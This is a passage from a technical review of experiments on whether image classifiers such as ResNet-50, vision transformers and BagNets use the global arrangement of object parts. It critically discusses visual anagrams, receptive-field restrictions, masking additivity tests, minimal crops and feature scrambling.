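The published formula has the first animal's prompt in both terms, which must be a misprint, since it would produce a wolf in both orders of the squares. Rearranging squares of random noise gives random noise again, so the model can handle the rearranged image as well as the original. Over many steps, the image comes to resemble a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The first round produces an image 64 pixels wide and the second one 256 pixels wide, so each finished square is 64 pixels wide. The details inside each square are arranged the same way in both pictures, so the test can't show whether a network uses that arrangement.

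The prompts ask for a painting of the animal in simple black paint on a grey background. The nine animals are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The set contains 72 pairs, or 144 images, which matches the 9 × 8 possible ordered pairs of different animals.

### The Configural Shape Score

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. For N pairs, it is

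CSS = (1/N) × (number of pairs with both answers right)

Most of the networks classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers score each animal by the highest logit among its classes and pick the animal with the highest score. The number of classes per animal ranges from 3 for bunnies to 11 for lizards. This may slightly favour "lizard" when a network has little evidence, because the highest of 11 logits tends to exceed the highest of 3.

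A network that guessed at random would solve a pair with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2 per cent, which is less than one pair in 72. A network that was insensitive to the order of the patches would solve none.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks. Many were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide the image into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to share information among all of them. The table shows five of the scores and the number of pairs each percentage implies.

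| Network | Trained on | Pairs solved, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ImageNet labels | 12 | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | images without labels | 44 | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 56 | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (transformer) | images with captions | 56 | 77.78% |

ImageNet accuracy does not explain these differences. The supervised ViT-B/16 classifies 76.35 per cent of ImageNet images correctly and the SigLIP network 74.96 per cent, yet SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. The best networks scored nearly as well as human volunteers, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose among nine animal icons.

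With 72 pairs, a gap of five, like that between ResNet-50 and the supervised ViT, could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore made 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 networks again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at r = 0.99. This makes the broad ranking secure, but the scores span such a wide range that small changes among the weakest networks would barely affect the correlation.

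### Is ResNet-50 blind to arrangement?

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) write in *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract on the same 86 networks, that convolutional networks and transformers trained on labels "fail" at this task. That is too strong for ResNet-50, which is poor at the task but far above chance. Random guessing would solve 12 or more of the 72 pairs less than once in a billion attempts, and a network that ignored the order of the patches would solve none.

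The word fits some label-trained transformers even less well. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each absolute position in the image. Label-trained versions with rotary position embedding, which makes attention depend on the relative positions of squares, scored between 48.61 and 52.77 per cent.

The test did not shift the whole animal, so a network might solve a pair by using absolute position instead of relative arrangement. But transformers evidently do not need absolute position to solve half of the pairs, since the rotary scheme without an absolute code reached 51.38 per cent, and adding one left the score unchanged. Convolutional filters also work with relative positions, so a lack of access to them does not explain ResNet-50's low score.

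A low score can also mean that a network has trouble recognising the paintings at all. If it classified each picture correctly with probability a, and its errors within a pair were independent, its score would be a². ResNet-50's score of 16.67 per cent would then correspond to classifying 41 per cent of single pictures correctly. A network that ignores the order of the patches could classify up to half of the single pictures correctly and still solve no pairs. Comparing the two measures for each network would show how much of its difficulty comes from the order of the patches. Doshi and colleagues report that even networks with low scores can classify single anagram pictures, but they do not give the accuracies.

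### Shared patches in the hidden layers

The researchers also looked for the stage in each network at which shared patches no longer make two pictures' activation patterns similar. They used 60 picture pairs of each of three kinds: same patches but different animals, different patches and different animals, and different patches but the same animal. At each layer they calculated the cosine similarity of the two activation patterns, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions.

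In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, pictures that shared patches were the most alike. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal became more alike than pictures of different animals, and in the later layers they were the most alike. By the last layers, sharing patches no longer affected similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures that shared patches were the most alike at every layer, and at the last layer pictures of the same animal were only slightly more alike than pictures of different animals.

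For every network, the researchers measured the influence of shared patches by taking the similarity between pictures with the same patches but different animals, then subtracting the similarity between pictures that differed in both. They calculated the influence of the animal category in a similar way. In the last layer, networks with higher Configural Shape Scores tended to show less influence from shared patches (r = −0.70) and more from the animal category (r = 0.80).

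Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because a network that names the animals correctly needs to represent two wolves as alike in some respect. A high score and a strong influence of category therefore tend to occur together, whatever the mechanism. The correlations were at least as strong among the DINOv2 networks (−0.86 and 0.94), which were trained without categories, but their scores still come from a classifier that predicts categories from the same activations.

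The similarities in ResNet-50 also do not prove that its answers ignore arrangement. Cosine similarity depends on every direction of the activations, while the classifier uses only a few. If most of the last layer's activity describes local detail, two pictures with the same patches will have a high cosine similarity even if a small part of the activity distinguishes the wolf from the elephant. The 12 solved pairs suggest that such a part exists.

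*The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation* (Tang, Chin and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern across layers. The study changed either the objects in a scene or their layout and tested four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50. Each network was more sensitive to layout changes in its early stages and to object changes in its later ones. The early sensitivity may arise simply because early feature maps have many cells, so moving an object changes which cells respond even if the network doesn't use the layout.

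### Could the joins between patches give the answer away?

The two pictures are built from the same patches, but they can differ in the features that form where patches meet. Two patches that each contain half a curve may form an ear in one picture and no recognizable feature in the other. A network could detect such small features along the borders and ignore the rest of the layout, a strategy that Doshi and colleagues call "border hacking".

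The paper's control uses BagNets, whose small windows can detect features at a join but cannot relate distant patches. The third column below gives the share of windows that cross a join, which was calculated from the size of the squares and does not come from the paper.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Windows that cross a join | Pairs solved, of 72 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.38% | 21% | 2 | 2.78% |
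| BagNet-17 | 55.08% | 41% | 1 | 1.38% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.28% | 75% | 4 | 5.5% |

The first two networks do no better than guessing. BagNet-33, which has the most windows on the joins, may do slightly better, since a network that guessed would solve four or more pairs only about once in 80 attempts.

BagNets are also worse classifiers in general, which weakens the comparison. As a rough estimate, if accuracy on each painting falls in proportion to ImageNet accuracy, and the pair score falls with the square of accuracy on each painting, a network with SigLIP's abilities but BagNet-33's general accuracy would solve about 56 × (61.28 / 74.96)² ≈ 37 pairs. BagNet-33 solves four, so its lower accuracy cannot explain the gap. SigLIP therefore does not solve most pairs by using features small enough to fit in BagNet-33's windows.

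The control is much weaker for ResNet-50. The same calculation gives about 8 pairs, using the 74 per cent accuracy that Burgert and colleagues measured for a standard version. The difference between 8 and 4 could be chance, so local features at the joins could explain much of ResNet-50's 12 pairs.

BagNets could also do poorly even if the joins contain enough information to solve the task, because these networks learned their features from photographs and may never have learned the ones that would help here. Training a BagNet on some anagrams and testing it on others would show whether the joins contain enough information.

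A network might also use features somewhat wider than 33 pixels. For example, it might recognise an ear formed by two neighbouring squares without registering where the ear is on the head. It would then be using the arrangement of the patches only over a short distance, and the claim that both answers require sensitivity to the "global" configuration would be too strong. There is separate evidence that DINOv2-B/14 uses relations over longer distances. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers restricted attention in a middle layer to squares at most two steps (28 pixels) away, but barely changed when they blocked the nearby squares instead. The same test can't be run on ResNet-50 because it has no attention layers.

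Cropping the images adds a smaller complication. The researchers trim each picture from 256 to 224 pixels, which removes a 16-pixel strip from every side. Twelve of the 16 squares touch the edge of the picture, and a square that is at the edge in one order and in the middle in the other loses a quarter of its width in only one of them. The networks therefore do not receive exactly the same contents in both orders. In principle, even a network that ignores order could benefit from this, though the BagNets' scores suggest that the advantage is slight.

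### What the painted stimuli add

Painting the animals in black on grey removes the colours and fur patterns that often identify them in photographs. It also makes the test feasible, because a square of tiger stripes would be hard to reuse in a convincing picture of a frog. However, none of the pictures resembles the photographs used to train ResNet-50, while the training data for networks that use captioned web images, such as SigLIP, probably included many paintings and drawings. Some of SigLIP's advantage may come from this difference in training data.

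One comparison in the study is evidence against this as the main explanation. Training networks on the repainted ImageNet of Geirhos and colleagues had little or no effect on their Configural Shape Score. The random painting styles of those images differ from black paint on grey, but if unfamiliar brushwork were the main obstacle, this training would probably have raised the score somewhat.

The earlier index of Doshi and colleagues, which is based on shuffled photographs, gave the same result. Training on repainted images raised ResNet-50's preference for outline from 0.214 to 0.814 but its index only from 0.242 to 0.250. Doshi and colleagues also concluded that networks in general, including transformers, were insensitive to configuration, but in the anagram test some transformers solved most of the anagrams. Both the networks and the method may explain this difference, since the earlier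 set had only seven vision transformers and the index measured hidden activations.

Networks with high Configural Shape Scores also tend to be robust to noise added to photographs (r = 0.81). Doshi and colleagues regard this as a benefit of processing the configuration of parts. The correlation could equally mean that the score partly measures tolerance of unusual images.

### Rearranged silhouettes

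Baker and Elder's study of 2022 used pictures with one correct answer instead of two. They started from black silhouettes of animals and cut each one in half horizontally. Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, describes the two kinds of altered picture. For the "fragmented" version, Baker and Elder mirrored the top half from left to right and left it displaced sideways, so that the animal fell into two pieces. For the "Frankenstein" version they then lined the halves up again, which gave a single closed shape with most of its original curves but with, for instance, the head above the tail. (*Visual Anagrams* has the bottom half mirrored instead. The result is the same shape facing the other way.)

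People recognised the Frankenstein animals less well than the intact ones. According to YFile, the news site of Elder's university, York, the rearranged shapes confused people but not the networks. A model that used local curves but ignored their arrangement would behave as the networks did, because the curves are still there and the correct answer has not changed.

AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that modifying the networks' architecture and training to make them more brain-like did not produce configural processing. None of the networks could accurately predict people's judgements on individual trials.

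The rearrangement disturbs people much more for some animals than for others. Samet, who reused the shapes to study brain responses, grouped the shapes by how strongly the rearrangement affected recognition in a task with nine possible answers. Accuracy fell by 23 to 50 per cent for the strongly affected shapes, with an average of 33.9 per cent. It fell by an average of 1.4 per cent for the weakly affected shapes, and people recognised at least one of these slightly better after the change.

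Doshi and colleagues criticise the method because mirroring the top half of a silhouette changes nothing if the silhouette is symmetrical from left to right, so neither a person nor a network could react. They add that black silhouettes may also hide subtle differences in configuration. Symmetrical shapes would make any observer look less sensitive to arrangement, but they cannot explain why people and networks differed on the same set of silhouettes.

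Mirroring reverses the curves in one half of the animal as well as moving them, so a network that depended on the direction of each curve could perform worse for this reason alone. Standard ImageNet training flips whole photographs at random, which teaches networks to tolerate the reversal. Their steady performance is therefore good evidence that they do not need the two halves to face the same way. The anagrams, with sixteen movable pieces, more thoroughly test the separate question of whether networks respond to a change in the order of parts within a half.

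The two studies have consistent results for convolutional networks trained on object categories, though they measure different things. The silhouette study shows that these networks can recognise an animal without the correct layout of its halves, and the anagram study shows that ResNet-50 usually cannot use the layout when nothing else distinguishes the animals.

### Training networks to use arrangement

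According to AZoLifeSciences, Elder suggested that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories to match people's sensitivity to configuration. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) trained networks on tasks in which arrangement was the only useful cue. Their study, *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, appeared in *Communications Biology* the following year.

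The researchers placed four handwritten letters in a picture 100 pixels wide, divided into 25 sections. In the "configural" task, every class had the letters L, R, N and M, but in a different layout. In the "local" task, the layout was always the same and the letters differed. Each task had 24 classes. The networks, which included ResNet-50, first learned single letters. They then learned to match a new picture, rotated or reduced to as little as 0.4 of its size, to one of four examples. The final test used four classes absent from training.

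The networks did less well on the configural task with only four training classes, but they soon reached their best performance with more classes. Replacing the letters with A, C, E and F, which the networks had never seen in these patterns, did not reduce performance on the configural task. Unfamiliar letters considerably reduced accuracy on the local task.

Networks trained on the local task also had some success on the configural one, probably because they had learned where a letter was relative to its neighbours. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the letters of the local task in random positions. Networks still learned the task they were trained on, but now did poorly on the other.

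Convolutional networks can thus learn to use a layout, but the letters test a simpler ability than the anagrams do. Most of each letter picture is empty, and the classes seem to differ in which sections are filled, so a network could match the pattern of four dark spots without detecting which letter is where. The success with unfamiliar letters fits this explanation well. In an anagram, both pictures fill every square of the grid, so the network has to detect which piece is where.

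In another experiment, Jang and colleagues gave each class both its own letters and its own layout. Networks trained on these classes did clearly better when only the layout distinguished the test pictures than when only the letters did. When a picture is shrunk to 0.4 of full size, a letter 20 pixels wide becomes 8 pixels wide, which makes it hard to read but leaves the layout recognisable. The preference for layout fits the researchers' hypothesis that arrangement is useful because it survives changes in viewing conditions. The preference also depended on the network and its training. An ImageNet-pretrained transformer favoured layout more strongly than a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining, while recurrent connections made no noticeable difference.

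To see where in ResNet-50 the preference arises, they took the 20 pictures that most excited each unit and measured how consistently these belonged to one class. With H as the entropy of the classes among those pictures, in bits, and N = 4 classes, the sensitivity is

S = 1 − H / log₂ N

The measure is 1 if all 20 pictures belong to one class and 0 if they are spread evenly over the four classes. Units in early layers were more sensitive to letters, and units in later layers were more sensitive to layout. Tang and colleagues found the reverse order for scenes, but the two studies used different measures, and Jang's networks had learned a task that rewarded using layout.

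Training a network to use the arrangement of parts does not always work. Jang and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which networks were trained to classify by overall configuration and ignore the local elements, but failed to do so. They suggest that the stimuli, the training objective or the range of transformations might explain the difference, but did not test which of these mattered.

Another approach discourages a network from using local features. In *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary convolutional network alongside a BagNet and penalised it for forming internal representations similar to the BagNet's. The images were handwritten digits that could be identified by either colour or shape. After the researchers shuffled the colours, the ordinary network still classified 42.6 per cent of the digits correctly, while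 the BagNet fell to chance, 10 per cent. The penalty seems to have pushed the network towards shape, but the abstract gives no result for an ordinary network trained without it. A digit's shape is also largely its contour, so the experiment does not show that the network learned to use the arrangement of separate parts.

Faces provide a more natural test, since all faces have the same parts in nearly the same places. Jang and colleagues trained networks to recognise up to 350 people, then showed them computer-generated faces that differed either in their features, such as the size of the eyes, or in the spacing of the features. The networks were better at telling faces apart when the spacing differed than when the features did. Networks trained on 350 ImageNet categories did not have this advantage, so it is not merely due to the spacing changes being larger or more visible. *Deep convolutional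 neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* also found that two face-trained convolutional networks with different designs detected changes in both the configuration and the features of a face.

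## Limiting how much of the image each unit can see

An experimenter can test how well a classifier performs with no large-scale layout, rather than with the wrong layout that rearranging patches produces. One way is to build the network so that each unit depends on only a small patch of the image. Another is to give an unaltered network a small crop. Both methods measure how large a region the classifier needs to recognize an object, without moving any of the object's parts. If small regions are enough, the classifier does not need the arrangement of parts at larger scales. If it needs large regions, the reason may be the arrangement, or only that large regions contain more parts.

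### Building a BagNet

Brendel and Bethge made their BagNets by altering ResNet-50. They replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, changed a few strides, and kept just enough 3 × 3 filters to give receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. By the formula given earlier, a filter k positions wide widens the receptive field by k − 1 times the product of all earlier strides, so a 1 × 1 filter adds nothing. For example, once the earlier strides multiply to 8, one more 3 × 3 filter adds 2 × 8 = 16 pixels, which is the difference between the 17-pixel and 33-pixel versions.

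The convolutional layers compute 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier converts these into one score per class. The scores for a class form a heatmap, which shows how much evidence each patch provides for that class. The network averages each heatmap to get the class's logit. Patches overlap, but each score depends only on the pixels in its own patch.

With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches, this fell to 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning prominent in 2012. Earlier bag-of-features models, whose features were largely designed by hand, had reached about 75 per cent.

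The exact strength of each patch's evidence matters little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score above a threshold with one and every other score with zero, so the network only counted the patches in favour of each class. At some thresholds, the top-five accuracy of BagNet-33 fell by only 3 to 4 points.

The heatmaps also show which patches count. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and grooms by the place where suit meets neck. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence is often fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses a BagNet to obtain similarly local explanations from a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned examples. In the usual version, built on ResNet-50, each part can depend on a region 427 pixels wide. (The figure of 483 given earlier is for a ResNet-50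 that applies its strides one layer sooner in each block.)

### What the result proves

The BagNet result shows that a network can include the correct class in its top five guesses for most ImageNet images without relating parts more than 33 pixels apart. It can still use the arrangement of parts within that distance. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2 per cent of a 224-pixel image, which is enough to contain an eye above a beak if the bird appears small, and the layers before the averaging step can use their layout. Brendel and Bethge therefore go too far when they conclude that ImageNet can be solved "without any notion of spatial relationships".

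The result also does not show how an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies the same images. A network that can use larger features may do so even where smaller ones would suffice. The two networks also differ in accuracy. Knowing the architecture would not settle the question either, because *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* found that two ResNet-50s with different training responded very differently to shuffled patches.

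Brendel and Bethge therefore compared the networks' behaviour directly. The logits of BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches correlated with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88, respectively. These figures are weak evidence of a shared method, because any two accurate classifiers must give high scores to many of the same classes. The researchers call the correlation only a first hint.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers used BagNet heatmaps to choose the 100 most important squares of each image, each 8 pixels wide, and masked them in the input to other networks. The masks covered about 13 per cent of the image. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class was 0.263 with the heatmaps of the 17-pixel BagNet, compared with 0.379 for the best of four methods that locate important pixels using ResNet-50's own internal workings. Masking with the same BagNet heatmaps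 also lowered the probability more than all four methods did on VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones.

Ordinary networks thus depend heavily on the same small regions as BagNets, but they may combine those regions differently. Masking an eye would lower a network's confidence whether the network requires the eye to be above a beak or only requires it to be present. The masking experiment therefore shows which regions the networks use, but not whether the regions' relative positions matter.

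How much a small receptive field reduces accuracy also depends on the task. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025) trained both designs to grade two eye diseases from retinal photographs 512 pixels wide. They also tested a BagNet followed by attention layers, which can relate distant patches.

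| Accuracy | BagNet-33 | ResNet-50 | BagNet-33 with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| Macular degeneration | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.768 |

For diabetic retinopathy, the small receptive field did not reduce accuracy, although the accuracies are less impressive than they look because 73 per cent of the images showed no disease. For macular degeneration, it reduced accuracy by nearly 4 points, and adding attention layers recovered more than half of that loss. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the larger lesions of macular degeneration favour larger receptive fields, which would make the loss an effect of the size of the parts rather than their arrangement. The attention layers also roughly quadrupled the number of parameters, so the improvement may not come entirely from relating distant patches.

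### Testing whether distant patches interact

A BagNet's logit is an average of separate patch scores, so it has an additivity property that other networks can be tested for. If an experimenter masks several parts of an image, with gaps between them wider than the network's receptive field, each patch overlaps at most one mask. Each patch score therefore changes exactly as it would if that mask were the only one. The drop in the logit from all the masks together then equals the sum of the drops from each mask alone, which is the additivity equation given earlier.

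To test how close other networks come to additivity, Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares of width q. They masked every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, by replacing each square's contents with their average colour. They recorded the change in the logit when they masked all these squares at once, and the sum of the changes when they masked them one at a time. They measured additivity by the correlation between these two quantities. A BagNet would give a correlation of 1, and a lower correlation indicates that the squares interact.

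VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart, although its receptive field is 212 pixels wide and its final layers can combine information from the whole image. The ResNets and DenseNet, which are deeper and more accurate, showed more of these interactions. In a ResNet, they must arise before the final average, because averaging and a linear classifier only add up contributions from separate cells. Some cells must therefore combine information from several of the masked regions.

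A high correlation shows that the joint drop is proportional to the sum of the separate drops, not that the two are equal. If the separate drops added up to 2, 4 and 6 in three images and the joint drops were 4, 8 and 12, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every joint drop was twice the sum. The test also changes the size of the masks along with the distance between them, so the results cannot show whether interactions weaken because the parts are farther apart or because they are larger.

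Interactions between parts need not depend on their arrangement. Suppose one visible wheel is enough for a network to classify an image as a bicycle. Masking either wheel alone then leaves the bicycle score unchanged, but masking both lowers it greatly. These effects are far from additive, yet the network would respond in the same way if the wheels were anywhere else in the image. Masking removes parts without moving the rest, so it cannot separate co-occurrence from arrangement. To do that, an experimenter would have to move one of two interacting parts and check whether the interaction changed.

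The test is therefore most useful when it finds no interaction. In VGG-16, distant parts contribute almost additively, which is evidence that the network does not make substantial use of their relative arrangement. This is consistent with its high accuracy on texturised images. For ResNets and DenseNet, the result does not establish whether they use the arrangement.

A classifier's score can be a sum over patches without being additive in this sense. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built a transformer whose patches do not exchange information, so the final score is a sum of one contribution from each patch. However, the attention weights must add up to 1, so each patch's weight depends on all the others, and masking one patch changes the contributions of the rest. The version they adopted also merges neighbouring patches in its later layers, which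 widens the region of the image that each contribution depends on.

### How interactions depend on the rest of the image

A more recent measure asks how the interaction between two patches varies with the amount of the image around them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, let v(S) be the network's score when only the patches in the set S are visible. The interaction between patches i and j, given the other visible patches S, is

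Δv(i, j, S) = [v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] − [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is what patch i adds to the score when j is visible, and the second is what it adds when j is hidden. If S is the rest of the image, their difference is the sum of the drops from masking i and j separately, minus the drop from masking both, so it is zero for an additive score. Deng and colleagues averaged this interaction over sets S of the same size m, which they call the order of the interaction, and compared its typical magnitude across orders.

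The results formed a U shape. Interactions were strong when fewer than about a tenth or more than about nine tenths of the other patches were visible, and weak when about half were. The pattern appeared in AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and several ResNets, and also in vision transformers and networks for text and three-dimensional shapes. In the training runs examined, it was present by the tenth pass through the data and persisted to the end. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), the earlier conference version, reported the same pattern in convolutional networks.

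Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of possible contexts. There are few ways to choose almost none or almost all of the other patches, but an enormous number of ways to choose half. With n patches in total, the number of sets of size m is the binomial coefficient C(n − 2, m). Under their assumptions, the strength of the training signal for interactions of order m is proportional to

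(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

The signals from the many half-complete contexts point in different directions and largely cancel out. This formula matches the measured curves closely, but only when the researchers replace n with a much smaller number, which makes the match less striking. They justify the smaller number by the redundancy of the network's features.

These findings refine the additivity test but do not establish what its interactions mean. Brendel and Bethge always left at least three quarters of the image visible, so their test provides little evidence about interactions when about half is visible, where Deng and colleagues found them weakest. The new measure does not replace the 30-pixel result, because it groups interactions by the amount of context rather than the distance between patches, and even neighbouring patches can have a high-order interaction. Deng and colleagues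 describe high-order interactions as capturing "global, long-range semantic relations", but they too hid patches without moving them. A dependence on many parts occurring together, regardless of their arrangement, would produce the same result.

Their choice of score adds another difficulty. They give the log-odds of the correct class as an example of v, and these log-odds depend non-linearly on the logits of all the other classes. With more than two classes, even a BagNet would generally show some interactions on this measure, although each of its logits is additive.

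### Receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels

The BagNet experiments cover only small receptive fields and only photographs. Farahat and colleagues built a series of residual networks (the family to which ResNet-50 belongs) with receptive fields 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels wide. All five have the same number of layers but differ in the width of their filters. For example, the researchers increased the receptive field from 47 to 95 pixels by widening three filters from one position to three, at a stage where each widened filter adds 16 pixels.

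They trained the networks on three collections of images:

- Sketchy, with 75,471 black-and-white drawings in 125 classes, which have contours but no surface texture
- Animals, with 37,322 colour photographs in 50 classes
- ImageNet

Accuracy rose with the width of the receptive field and then levelled off. The effect was largest for sketches, smaller for ImageNet, and smallest for the animal photographs. A patch of fur may identify an animal, but a short piece of a drawn line could belong to almost anything. It is therefore risky to generalise from ImageNet, because a restriction that lowers accuracy only slightly on animal photographs can lower it severely on drawings.

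Wider filters also have more weights, so the larger networks might have done better because they had more parameters. To control for this, Farahat and colleagues added channels to an 11-pixel network until it had as many parameters as the 227-pixel one. Its accuracy rose only slightly, and on sketches it remained below that of an ordinary network with a receptive field of just 15 pixels. The width of the receptive field, not the number of parameters, must therefore account for most of the difference.

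The paper calls these widths "effective", but they are theoretical maxima. The region that appreciably influences a cell grows more slowly, so increasing the nominal width from 95 to 227 pixels adds less than 132 pixels of usable width. This may explain part of the levelling-off.

The series also tests whether ordinary networks work like BagNets. For 400 images from each collection, the researchers measured how much a network's activations differed between each pair of images, and then how well one network's pattern of differences predicted another's. The smaller a network's receptive field, the worse its pattern predicted that of the 227-pixel network, and the prediction was worst for sketches. In one ImageNet example, the 11-pixel network represented jacamars much like bee-eaters and hummingbirds, which share their colours and small features. So even when restricted networks classify many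 images correctly, they represent them differently from a network with a full receptive field.

None of this shows that the larger networks use the arrangement of parts, so Farahat and colleagues then scrambled the features inside their networks.

### The smallest crop a network can recognise

Restricting the input makes it possible to test a network without changing its architecture. Farahat and colleagues adapted a search procedure from research on human vision. It starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and runs as follows:

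1. Cut four overlapping crops from the image, one from each corner, each with 75 per cent of its height and width.
2. Enlarge each crop to 224 × 224 pixels and give it to the network.
3. Repeat the process with every crop that the network still classifies correctly.
4. Stop along each branch when the network fails on all four crops.

The last crop the network recognises on a branch is a minimal recognisable configuration, or MIRC. The researchers recorded the deepest level the search reached for each image. The table shows what some of these levels mean; its figures follow from the procedure and do not come from the paper.

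| Level | Width of crop in original pixels | Share of image area | Original pixels across an 11-pixel receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 224 | 100% | 11 |
| 2 | 126 | 32% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 71 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 3.2% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 22 | 1.0% | 1.1 |

Networks with larger receptive fields succeeded on smaller crops, although one might expect them to need larger ones. The 227-pixel network could recognise a zebra from its face or a patch of stripes, while the 11-pixel network needed more of the animal, especially in sketches. The difference between these two networks was again largest for sketches and smallest for the Animals collection.

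Farahat and colleagues explain this by how specific the features are. An 11-pixel feature, such as a short dark edge, occurs in many classes, so a network needs many such features, spread over a large area, to classify the image correctly. A larger feature, such as a zebra's muzzle, may occur in only one class, in which case it is enough to identify the class.

Enlarging the crops probably contributes too. By level 6, an 11-pixel receptive field covers only two pixels of the original image (last column of the table), so a stripe that used to fit inside it no longer does. The 227-pixel network can still relate everything in the crop. Networks with small receptive fields therefore face a harder task at each level, in addition to having less specific features.

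Another result suggests that enlargement is not the whole explanation. When the researchers added layers that combined the small-field networks' features across the image, the networks succeeded on smaller crops. This improvement disappeared when they trained the same layers on features in scrambled positions. The enlargement was the same in both cases, so the benefit must have come from the spatial relations between features.

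The crops alone provide little evidence about arrangement. A crop preserves the layout of whatever it contains, so a correct classification shows only that the network does not need the rest of the image. The search also selects the most favourable location in each image, and a network biased towards certain classes can be correct by luck. In the Animals collection, many images reached level 10, where a crop is about 13 pixels wide, because they belonged to classes that the networks tended to predict when they could not identify the animal.

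Farahat and colleagues estimate that the features needed for reliable recognition span at most about 4 to 5 per cent of the image's area. They base this on the first network rather than on the crops. Even for sketches, widening that network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels had little further effect, and 47² / 224² is 4.4 per cent. The same region is about a fifth as wide as the image, which sounds much less local. The estimate helps to reconcile the paper's conclusions that networks can use "relatively long-range" relations and that they do not use global shape, because 47 pixels is long compared with an 11-pixel feature but short compared with most of the objects.

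### Minimal crops for people and a video model

In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) applied a similar search to 36 short first-person videos of kitchen tasks. The search continued from a crop if at least half of the human participants could name the action. The researchers then gave the same crops to Side4Video, a transformer-based model.

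Human accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action, when people saw the smaller crops instead of the minimal crops they were cut from. The model's confidence changed by less than 6 points for 12 of the 14 actions, and rose slightly for two of those 12. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that people depend on a few critical details, such as a hand touching an object, while the model relies more on the surroundings.

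The contrast is partly a product of the method. By definition, at least half of the participants recognise a minimal crop and fewer than half recognise any of the smaller ones, so human accuracy has to fall at that point. The selection doesn't require the model's confidence to fall there. In some cases that confidence also had little room to fall, as with one action for which 0.15 was enough to count as recognition. A search based on the model's own answers, like the one Farahat and colleagues ran, would show whether the model has equally sharp limits elsewhere in the videos.

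## Shuffling feature maps inside the network

Feature scrambling rearranges the parts of an image without damaging them. Cropping and masking leave the visible parts in their original arrangement, and shuffling squares of the image damages the parts. In feature scrambling, the network processes an intact image up to some middle layer, the experimenter permutes the cells of that layer's feature map, and the later layers continue from the permuted map. The early layers have already detected the parts by then, so the shuffle doesn't cut through them or add edges to the image. Each cell keeps all its channel values, so the map still contains the same detected parts, but in different places.

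Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, used an early form of the method. They permuted the cells of AlexNet's feature maps differently for every image and gave the result to a linear classifier that detected 20 kinds of object in photographs. In another version, they kept only each channel's maximum over all cells. The table gives the mean average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that do not.

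| Convolutional layer | Intact | Cells shuffled | Maximum over cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

Shuffling the cells and taking each channel's maximum over them both discard the cells' positions, but shuffling hurts performance more at every layer. The linear classifier has a separate weight for each channel at each cell, so a random order adds noise to its input, while the maximum gives it one value per channel that doesn't depend on the order. The loss from shuffling therefore overstates the value of the lost positions. A linear classifier also just adds up separate contributions from each cell, so it could not have used their relative arrangement. Testing for that requires later layers that combine cells non-additively.

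### A network in two parts

Farahat and colleagues built such a test from two networks. They first trained a base network with a small receptive field to classify images, removed its pooling and classification layers, and froze its weights. They then attached a follow-up network of four residual units with 3 × 3 filters, followed by global average pooling and a new classifier. They trained only the follow-up network. The base network detects parts of a known size, and the follow-up network can combine them.

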